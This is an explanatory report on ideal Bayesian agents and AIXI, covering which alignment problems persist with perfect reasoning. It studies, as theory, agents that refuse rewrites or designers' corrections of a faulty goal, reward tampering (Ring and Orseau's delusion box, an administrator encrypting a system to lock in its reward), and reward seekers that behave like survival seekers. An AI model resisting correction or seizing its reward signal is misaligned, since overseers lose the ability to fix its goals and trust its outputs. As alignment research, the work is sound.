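# Which alignment problems disappear for ideal Bayesian agents and which remain

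## What is an ideal Bayesian agent?

An ideal Bayesian agent is a theoretical decision-maker that reasons without error. It starts with a probability for each way the world might be, correctly revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the best expected result by its own standard of value. No such agent exists, but philosophers and economists use it as a standard of rational belief and choice, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it as a model of what a machine would do if nothing limited its thinking.

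AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want from them. Researchers have described many ways this can fail. A system might drift away from its original goal, score well on its stated goal in a way its designers never wanted, misread what people value, resist correction, or deceive the people who judge it. Some of these failures may come from poor reasoning, which better reasoning would fix, while others may have different causes and persist in more capable systems. The ideal Bayesian agent helps to tell the two apart because any problem it still has can't be due to a reasoning mistake. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, acknowledge that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian, but they expect agents to move towards the ideal as they grow more intelligent.

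### Belief, evidence and choice

The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before a given piece of evidence arrives. The *likelihood* is the probability that a hypothesis gives to that evidence: how strongly one should have expected to see it if the hypothesis were true. The *posterior* is the agent's new set of probabilities once it has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' theorem connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

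$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same step as a procedure. The agent assigns zero probability to every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to one. If the agent thought one surviving possibility was twice as likely as another beforehand, it still does.

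To choose an action, the agent needs beliefs and a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability. The ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a button either succeeds or fails each time someone presses it. For the agent, a success has utility 3, a failure has utility −5, and not pressing has utility 0. The agent considers two hypotheses equally likely, one in which the button succeeds with probability 0.8 and one in which it succeeds with probability 0.4. It therefore assigns probability 0.6 to a success. One press has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so the agent doesn't press the button.

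Now the agent sees someone else press the button and succeed. Success had a likelihood of 0.8 under the better hypothesis and 0.4 under the worse one, so the posterior for the better hypothesis is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3. The chance of success also rises to 2/3 (the two figures match by coincidence), and the expected utility of a press becomes 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 5 = 1/3. The agent now presses the button, although only its beliefs have changed.

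The example allows the agent a single press. If it can press more than once, the first press has extra value because its result informs later choices. Suppose the agent may press twice and has seen nobody else try. The first press still loses 0.2 on average, but it succeeds with probability 0.6, and after a success the second press is worth 1/3 on average. The option of a second press therefore adds 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which exactly offsets the loss, so pressing and declining are equally good. With three presses available, starting at once is worth about 0.3, so the agent experiments even without being told to explore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports a general result of this kind, proved by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1967, that an agent that updates in the Bayesian way should always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision.

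These rules do not specify the agent's prior, so a complete description of an ideal agent has to include one. *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a field researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Under some coherent priors, she should now be more confident that the next raven will be black, and under others she should be less confident.

### AIXI and the universal prior

The best-known complete proposal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle *k* it takes an action *a*, and the environment returns an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is simply a number. AIXI aims for the largest total reward up to a final cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole decision rule into a single line. It is easier to follow in two. Write *e* for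 an observation together with its reward. The first line then gives each possible history a weight *w*:

$$w(e_1 \dots e_m) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\, =\, e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second uses those weights to choose the action for cycle *k*:

$$\text{action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big)\, w(e_1 \dots e_m)$$

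In the first line, *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each program *q* is a complete hypothesis about the world. Given the agent's actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The sum runs over all programs that print a particular history and gives each the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Hutter traces it to Epicurus's maxim to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's maxim to prefer the simplest.

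In the second line, the large bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle to the last. Maxima and sums alternate to its left: the agent picks its best action, averages over the environment's possible responses, picks its best next action given each response, and so on until the last cycle. The order matters because it lets later choices depend on what the agent has learned by then. The three-press calculation included the value of an exploratory press for the same reason.

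The formula needs no separate part for learning, because a program that contradicts the history so far prints the wrong string and drops out of the sum. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. The formula doesn't rescale these weights to sum to one, since multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change which action ranks highest. It represents environments that involve chance, such as the button, as mixtures of deterministic programs.

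*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, explains that AIXI earns the highest reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but not in every individual environment. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to its own prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier results showing that a bad choice of universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever converging on the best behaviour in its actual environment.

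### Why no computer can run AIXI

The weights cannot be computed exactly. Some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem established that no general procedure can tell these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can keep raising its estimate of a history's weight as more programs produce output, but it can never determine how much weight remains to be added.

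Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, determined how uncomputable this makes the agent. One obstacle is that two actions can be tied in value. In the two-press version of the button, simple arithmetic shows that pressing and declining are worth exactly the same. But AIXI's values are limits of endlessly improving estimates, and no finite number of improvements can show that two values are equal rather than very close. Another obstacle arises when AIXI plans over an infinite future, because the original definition then counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations.

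Hutter had described AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that some program could output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Leike and Hutter found that the original infinite-horizon agent is not limit-computable. A modified version is, if it counts reward from futures that end and accepts actions within a small margin of the best, but nobody can tell when its guesses have become good.

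So "unlimited computation" has to include a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. Even a very large computer could not run AIXI without one. Yudkowsky (2015), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere in physics exercises, which is unrealistic but hard to do without when trying to understand the complicated cases.

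### Three idealisations in one word

AIXI benefits from three separate assumptions, and it matters a good deal which of them an argument is using.

**Unlimited computation** means that the agent works out every consequence of its beliefs instantly and without error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game and can hold every possible game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what any given game would do if he pushed a given button.

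**Realizability** means that the true world is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives some weight. Computing power cannot substitute for it. The agent in the earlier example considers only success rates of 0.8 and 0.4. If the true rate is 0.62, the evidence in the long run fits 0.8 slightly better than 0.4, so even with perfect updating and unlimited observations the agent becomes practically certain of 0.8. It expects to gain 1.4 from every press and keeps pressing, although it loses 0.04 per press on average. It makes this mistake despite reasoning correctly, because its hypotheses never included the true rate.

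AIXI's list contains every computable environment, and Leike and Hutter reasonably call the assumption that the true environment is on this list "rather weak". Everitt and Hutter usually don't make this assumption in their analysis of Bayesian agents, which suggests that at least some conclusions about alignment don't depend on it.

The last assumption is that **the agent stands outside its world**. Alexei sees the game through a screen and affects it through a controller, and nothing in the game can tamper with his brain. AIXI is in the same position. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist" because AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can change its way of choosing actions. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is made of the same stuff as everything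 around her, and events can damage or rewrite her. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it.

Emmy's position therefore undermines all three assumptions. A thought experiment can still grant them separately. The agent that loses money on the 0.62 button has unlimited computation and stands outside its world, but lacks realizability. A pocket device with two hypotheses about a coin, one of which is true, has realizability but very little computing power. Even AIXI cannot satisfy all three assumptions in a world that contains it, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not.

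### The AI, the overseer, or both

Every alignment problem involves at least two parties, the AI and an overseer, meaning the person or institution that judges, trains or corrects the AI. Making the AI's reasoning ideal does not improve the overseer's. If anything, it widens the gap between them, because the AI can predict the overseer's mistakes better than the overseer can.

Assuming that the overseer is ideal is a separate assumption from assuming that the agent is. An ideal overseer draws the right conclusions from what it observes, but it does not observe everything. Suppose an AI presses the button ten times in private and then shows its overseer one success. A naive overseer raises its probability for the better hypothesis to 2/3, as the agent did earlier. An ideal overseer who knows how the AI picked its evidence stays very close to 1/2, because either kind of button would almost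 always produce at least one success in ten tries. The ideal overseer is not misled, but it still does not know which kind of button it has.

Even if both parties are ideal, they may want different things. Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the designer's, over the histories that the agent's behaviour produces, after putting both utilities on a common scale. The definition does not include how well either party reasons. In what follows, the AI is ideal and the overseer is human, unless both are described as ideal.

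### Where the goal comes from

A second agent faces the same button with the payoffs reversed, so that a success is worth −3 and a failure is worth 5. It has the same prior as the first agent, and after watching the same stranger succeed, it reaches the same posterior of 2/3. But it would have pressed the button at the start, for an expected gain of 0.2, and it declines after the stranger's success. The two agents agree about every fact but choose differently at every stage, and neither is making a mistake.

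*Decision Theory* describes expected utility theory as a minimal account of rationality, meant to leave aside the question of which desires are appropriate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies this idea to AI. He argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows that there may be objective moral facts, and even that anyone who fully grasped them would act on them. A system could still be superb at means-ends reasoning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

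The orthogonality thesis needs an argument for humans or neural networks, but almost no argument for an ideal agent. Armstrong observes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis would be "trivially true" for an AI with an explicit utility function, since a programmer could replace one function with another. The thesis also holds for AIXI, even though its goal, total reward, is part of its formula. The formula does not specify which events should produce reward, and the goal itself can be replaced. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that an optimal policy still exists when any continuous utility function over histories replaces the reward sum.

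Their work also shows that an agent's choice can depend on a value judgement about the end of everything. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but each use has an even chance of ending everything. If rewards lose half their weight with every step, always playing safe is worth 1 and always gambling is worth 2/3. This ranking assumes that the end of everything is worth exactly zero. An agent with the same beliefs that valued the end highly enough would gamble, and no amount of evidence would show it to be wrong.

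An ideal Bayesian agent's knowledge and utility are separate by construction. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says that classical decision theory assumes this separation, but argues that scenarios built on the orthogonality thesis are highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be right about organisms, and may even be right about some machines, but it doesn't apply to the ideal agent.

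Armstrong makes exceptions for goals so complicated that merely checking them would cripple the agent, and for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. Unlimited computation removes the difficulty with complicated goals, but not the difficulty with goals about the agent's own intelligence.

### The test

This report applies that contrast to each alignment problem. A problem **disappears** if making the reasoning ideal removes it. It **remains** if an ideal agent would still have it. It **changes form** if the answer depends on how the designers built the agent, or on which of the three idealisations one grants. These categories describe only where a problem comes from. A problem that disappears for an ideal agent can still be dangerous in practice, because every real system is a bounded agent, one with limited computation, memory or data.

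The button example includes one problem that disappears, one that remains and one that changes form. The first is that an agent that forgets the stranger's success turns down a bet worth 1/3, which exact updating fixes. The second arises if the builder wanted nobody to touch the button but entered a payoff of 3 for success by mistake. An agent that updates flawlessly still presses it, and more intelligence will not help. The third is the steady loss on the 0.62 button, which now depends on the agent's prior. The agent eventually learns to stop pressing if its prior includes the true rate, but no amount of computation will stop it if the prior excludes that rate.

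## Would an ideal agent keep its goals if it could rewrite itself?

A program that can edit its own code can, in principle, edit its own goal. Suppose the button agent has just watched the stranger succeed and is about to press, for an expected gain of 1/3. Before it presses, someone offers it a rewrite that reverses its payoffs. The rewritten agent would decline to press and so lose the expected gain of 1/3, as measured by the current payoffs. The agent uses those current payoffs to decide, so it refuses the rewrite, even though the rewritten agent would be satisfied with declining.

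### Judging a new goal by the old one

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) expects almost any sufficiently powerful AI to reason this way. A system has a strong reason to improve its own software because it benefits from the improvement for the rest of its existence. A modification that subtly changes its goal does harm for just as long. In his example, an agent that loves books acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist, and then works against everything it used to want. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to make its goal explicit and protect it.

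Omohundro allows for some odd exceptions. An agent might want its stored utility function to read zero for as long as possible, which it can best achieve by overwriting the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent facing an opponent might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and show the opponent the new code as a deterrent. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds the case of a criminal system that accepts law-abiding terms in its utility function to avoid imprisonment. Each of these agents still judges the change by its present goal, and makes the change because it serves that goal.

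In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because by the time it neglects the old goal, it no longer has that goal. This seems right if rationality only requires an agent to serve whatever goal it has at the moment. But an ideal Bayesian agent must also rank rewriting itself against its other available actions, and it does so using its current goal. If its utility function covers the whole future, that ranking takes into account everything that happens after the rewrite. An agent that cared only about the present step would have no reason to protect its goal.

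### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and finds that it holds only for agents that calculate value in a particular way. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or the policy that the agent will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The agent can make any modification at any time.

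Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. This *discount factor* γ is below 1, so the total discounted utility is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10.

Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the action and *h′* the history one step later. The agent currently has utility function *u*ₜ and evaluates a policy π. The action installs *u*ₜ₊₁ or πₜ₊₁ for the next step. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing the action:

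$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{realistic}}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\big]$$

In each line, *V* is the value of the rest of the future, calculated the same way as the *Q* on the left. The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that it will follow the new policy.

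Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for playing well. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by playing properly. After the rewrite, it has no reason to choose good moves and earns 0.1 per step. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

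| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent's optimal choice in any environment, not just with these numbers, is to switch to a utility function that always returns 1. Afterwards it might not care whether anyone turns it off, or it might care only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, which could make it very hard to stop.

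The ignorant agent is indifferent to being changed. It might damage its own circuits while doing something else, because it expects to carry on as before. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the assumption that their actions can't affect them are typically of this kind. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, is built on that assumption, so the result classes it as unsafe.

Every policy the realistic agent adopts will provably act as well as the original one, judged by the original utility function. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally, and a possible successor would act badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some positive probability, this successor has strictly lower expected utility than one that always acts well, so an optimal policy doesn't choose it. The same reasoning applies to each later successor.

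Bill Hibbard had already shown, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent will not modify its utility function if it makes a change only when the change is strictly better. This result depends heavily on that condition, since even an ignorant agent is safe if it always resolves a tie by leaving itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, and the realistic agent still makes only harmless changes. For example, it can replace its code with a faster version that behaves the same way. A utility function that punished all self-modification would rule out such improvements.

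Better reasoning would not fix the other two agents. The hedonistic agent already correctly maximises the quantity its designers gave it. The ignorant agent makes a false assumption about its own future, but in AIXI's case that assumption is part of the formula, so more computation would not correct it.

The theorem has limits even for the realistic agent. It assumes the agent knows what each modification would do. It also covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

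### When the agent is only nearly ideal

One might hope that an almost perfect agent would be almost as stable. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, tested this by adding small errors to the same model. They define four kinds of imperfect agent:

- An **ε-optimiser** may choose an action whose expected discounted utility is up to ε below the best available.
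- An **ε-misaligned** agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at any step.
- An **ε-ignorant** agent has probabilities for the next observation that are wrong by up to ε.
- An **ε-impatient** agent uses a discount factor that is too low, and so cares too little about the future.

The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents have faulty knowledge but choose perfectly given that knowledge. They never choose a successor that is worse by their own standards, so their successors act on the same slightly wrong knowledge, and the damage stays within a fixed limit. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the misaligned agent can lose at most 0.2 of a possible 10, however long it has been running. The ignorant agent can lose at most about 1.65. The ability to rewrite itself doesn't raise either agent's limit.

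The ε-optimiser is different because discounting makes distant losses look small. A loss of δ that begins at step *t* costs only γ^(t−1) × δ from the viewpoint of step 1. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε at the start can therefore accept a successor that will lose ε/γ^(t−1) from step *t* onwards. The total available sets the only other limit:

$$\text{expected loss at step } t \;\le\; \min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

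The loss at step *t* is how much less reward the agent can expect from then on under its current policy than under its original policy in the same position. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.01 at step 1 and grows about tenfold every 22 steps. It reaches about 1 at step 45 and the cap of 10 at step 67, when the agent may have nothing of value left to gain.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this bound. It can take a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0, and it switches to a new policy at every step. With the numbers above, its policies take the good action for 66 steps, giving an observer no warning, and then take the bad one for ever. Judged from step 1, this change lowers the value by less than 0.01, so the agent counts as an ε-optimiser.

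Reducing the error ε from one hundredth to one millionth delays the bound from reaching the cap by only 87 steps, to step 154. An agent with no error never drifts, but an agent with any fixed positive error has no long-run guarantee.

The bound describes a rather artificial worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would lose nearly as much. They assume unlimited power to self-modify and no people correcting the agent. Their contrast with agents that can't rewrite themselves also depends on their definition, which requires a fixed agent to stay within ε of the best at every point in its history. Without that requirement, a fixed policy could also perform well for 66 steps and then collapse. The rewriting agent meets the standard only at the start, and its successors aren't required to meet it.

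The importance of the result also depends on why the agent discounts. If γ = 0.9 expresses how much people really care about the future, then a collapse at step 67 matters very little by their own standard. If designers chose it because planning far ahead takes too much computation, as Tětek and colleagues think likely, the agent could ruin a future that people care about a great deal. A more patient agent takes longer to reach the cap. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 it takes 918 steps, but the total it can lose is 100.

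### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

The realistic agent can work out what any successor would do. In practice, an agent may want a successor because it can't work everything out itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) therefore adopts the *Vingean principle*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated in 2013. It requires a theory of self-trust to cover successors whose actions the agent can't predict, so the agent has to rely on general knowledge of how the successor makes decisions. A property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to remove it from its later versions, so that the property repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor.

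Early work on tiling studied agents that rely on proof. *Löbstacle* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) describes an AI that takes an action only after proving from its axioms that the outcome will be good. Suppose this AI designs a successor with the same axioms and rule. It can't foresee the successor's actions, but it knows the successor will act only after proving that the outcome will be good. To approve the design, the AI needs to show that if the successor proves an outcome will be good, it will be.

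This is harder than it sounds. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* sets out the difficulty in symbols. Let *P* be the statement that a certain action is safe, and let □*P* mean that the axioms prove *P*. The AI needs to prove □*P* → *P*, or "if the axioms prove that this action is safe, then it is safe". Löb's theorem, a result about any formal system strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, gives the condition for this:

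$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P$$

Here ⊢ means that the system proves what follows. By the theorem, the AI can prove that it should trust the successor's proof of *P* only if it can already prove *P* itself. It would have to check every future action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. It also cannot adopt □*P* → *P* as an axiom for every *P* and keep the same standard of proof, because the theorem would then make every *P* provable, including falsehoods such as 0 = 1.

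Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent can avoid it by choosing a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor in a long line would then have to be weaker than the last. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* explains that the strongest of the other repairs lead to contradictions, while weaker ones let an agent put off a task forever by always trusting a later version to do it. *Working through a small tiling result* makes a more hopeful proposal, in which a program proves that a safety proof will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. This works in a simple example, but the paper describes the approach as likely to be brittle.

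An ideal Bayesian agent has a much easier time because it doesn't need proof. Suppose it expects a successor to be right 99.9% of the time, gaining 10 when right and losing 1,000 when wrong. The successor's expected value is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9, so the agent builds it. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

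Avoiding the obstacle doesn't by itself prove that an agent will trust its successors, and Demski and colleagues try to prove the missing results. Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which means they choose the response to each observation that they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. The simplest version chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without one. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument is sound but not very informative, because an agent that settles every choice at the outset has no unpredictable successor to trust.

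A second version makes each choice when it comes up, which fits the Vingean principle better. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself either, but the proof requires much stronger assumptions. The agent must know how valuable its best later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This assumption is very hard to justify unless the agent has unlimited computation.

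*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to relax this assumption. It finds that an error in the agent's estimate of its later choices carries through to the result at the same size, and that under certain conditions the average error falls to zero as the agent learns. The agent can still make rare mistakes when its average error is zero, and a single bad rewrite may be permanent. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences.

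The Löbian obstacle disappears for the ideal agent, though it may still matter to engineers who want guarantees about real systems. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification. Recent progress in software verification and language models makes this more practical. Such a scheme can avoid the obstacle if the proof checker stays fixed, but the obstacle returns when a system tries to replace its own standard of proof.

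### An ideal agent that would change how it decides

Reflective stability requires an agent to keep its way of deciding as well as its goals, and some ideal agents would not keep their way of deciding. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent ranks actions by what they would cause. This makes no difference in the button case, but it matters in Newcomb's Problem, where a being that predicts people's choices offers the agent two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the being predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

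The prediction has already been made when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes can't change what is in them and always yields an extra $1,000. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, such an agent can expect about $11,000, while an agent that takes one box can expect $990,000.

Now suppose the agent learns about the game a day before the being makes its prediction. Rewriting itself to take one box would cause the being to predict one box, and so cause the million to be there. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewrite. Demski and colleagues regard this as a kind of inconsistency, since the theory recommends its own replacement. The agent keeps its goal, because it wants money as much as before and changes its decision rule to get more.

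Exact updating can also give an agent a reason to rewrite itself. In a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10 and gains nothing, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. If it expects the game, it has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand into an agent that pays. This applies to agents that follow causal decision theory and to those that follow *evidential decision theory*, which ranks actions by what they would indicate about the world.

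None of this contradicts the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment can't respond to an agent's self-modifications. A predictor that examines the agent's code does respond to them. So does the opponent in Omohundro's example, who backs down after reading about the new desire for revenge. Perfect predictors are fanciful, but an AI that deals with other AIs able to inspect its code could face a similar situation. (If the other AI is as powerful as the agent, even describing the situation formally takes a special device such as a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it.)

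### A stable goal can be the wrong goal

An ideal agent won't drift from its goal by accident if it foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present goal. But Everitt and colleagues say that safety from self-modification is "of little consolation" if the original utility function is bad, and their realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct it.

The same stability can also lead an agent to remove useful features of its design. Suppose designers build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want. The agent judges those future changes by its current function, so it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it no longer learns. Or suppose they make an agent occasionally try random actions to keep it from getting stuck with a false picture of the world. Each random action lowers its expected utility, so it has a reason to remove the feature.

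In his research agenda, *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he can imagine researchers completely solving the problem of how a bounded agent can trust itself, yet learning little about when people can trust an AI.

The mistyped button payoff shows why the two problems are separate. Suppose the builder, who wanted nobody to touch the button, notices the error and offers to correct it just after the agent has watched the stranger succeed. The agent expects to gain 1/3 by pressing, and the corrected agent wouldn't press. Under the mistyped payoffs, accepting the correction would lower its expected payoff by 1/3, so the agent turns it down for the same reason it turned down the reversed payoffs.

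## Would an ideal agent take control of its own reward signal?

The button agent aims for successes, which are events in the world, while AIXI aims for reward, which is a number it receives as input. AIXI can therefore interfere with whatever produces the number instead of doing what its designers meant to reward, an option the button agent lacks.

Researchers call taking control of one's own reward signal *reward tampering* or *wireheading*. The second name comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. The rats soon forgot to eat and sleep (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking. In other kinds, the agent exploits a measure that works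 as designed but captures the designers' goal badly. These are like a student learning only what will be on the exam, whereas wireheading is like altering the recorded marks.

Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that notices a variable in the computer's memory that always matches its reward. The administrator sets the variable far above its normal range, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower the value.

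### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave four ideal agents an easy way to tamper with their own inputs. Everything the world sends to an agent first passes through a "delusion box". Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box. The box initially passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything. The four agents learn and plan as AIXI does, and differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future. Ring and Orseau assume that each agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

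The **reward-seeking agent** programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in any world that has no box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

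$$p > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If the agent expects to earn 0.5 per step without tampering, a probability above 2/3 is enough. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a similar option, a grid square that lets the agent set all its future rewards to about 10¹⁶. *AIXIjs* describes wireheading as almost by definition the most rational choice for an agent that maximises reward.

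The **goal-seeking agent** gets a single payoff when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the payoff. Suppose the goal takes ten steps to reach, but the agent can fake the same observations in three. Faking is better if *p* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. The **prediction-seeking agent** gets a payoff each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to output observations that are easy to predict.

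Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. Its goal is to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it learns nothing about the world from outputs it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than theorems. Their argument about the knowledge seeker covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave much the same. All four agents reason equally well, so poor reasoning can't explain why three of them use the box. Those three value some feature of their own inputs, and the box lets them set those inputs.

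Ring and Orseau's next result suggests that a wireheaded agent could still do harm. They let the environment overwrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a trivial program that sets the box's output to zero. The agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its code survives, so the best reward seeker acts just like an agent whose only goal is survival.

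Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. Such an agent would not tamper with its inputs, but its goal does not refer to what people want. An agent that is curious about every part of the world might run experiments that people would hate.

### How an agent would discover the opportunity

Ring and Orseau's agents already know about the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a capable agent would discover for itself a way to control its reward signal. Cohen and Hutter's article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, explains the argument with a different box, a magic one that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent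 receives that reading as its reward.

The agent has to work out whether its reward equals the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far, because the two numbers have always been the same. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

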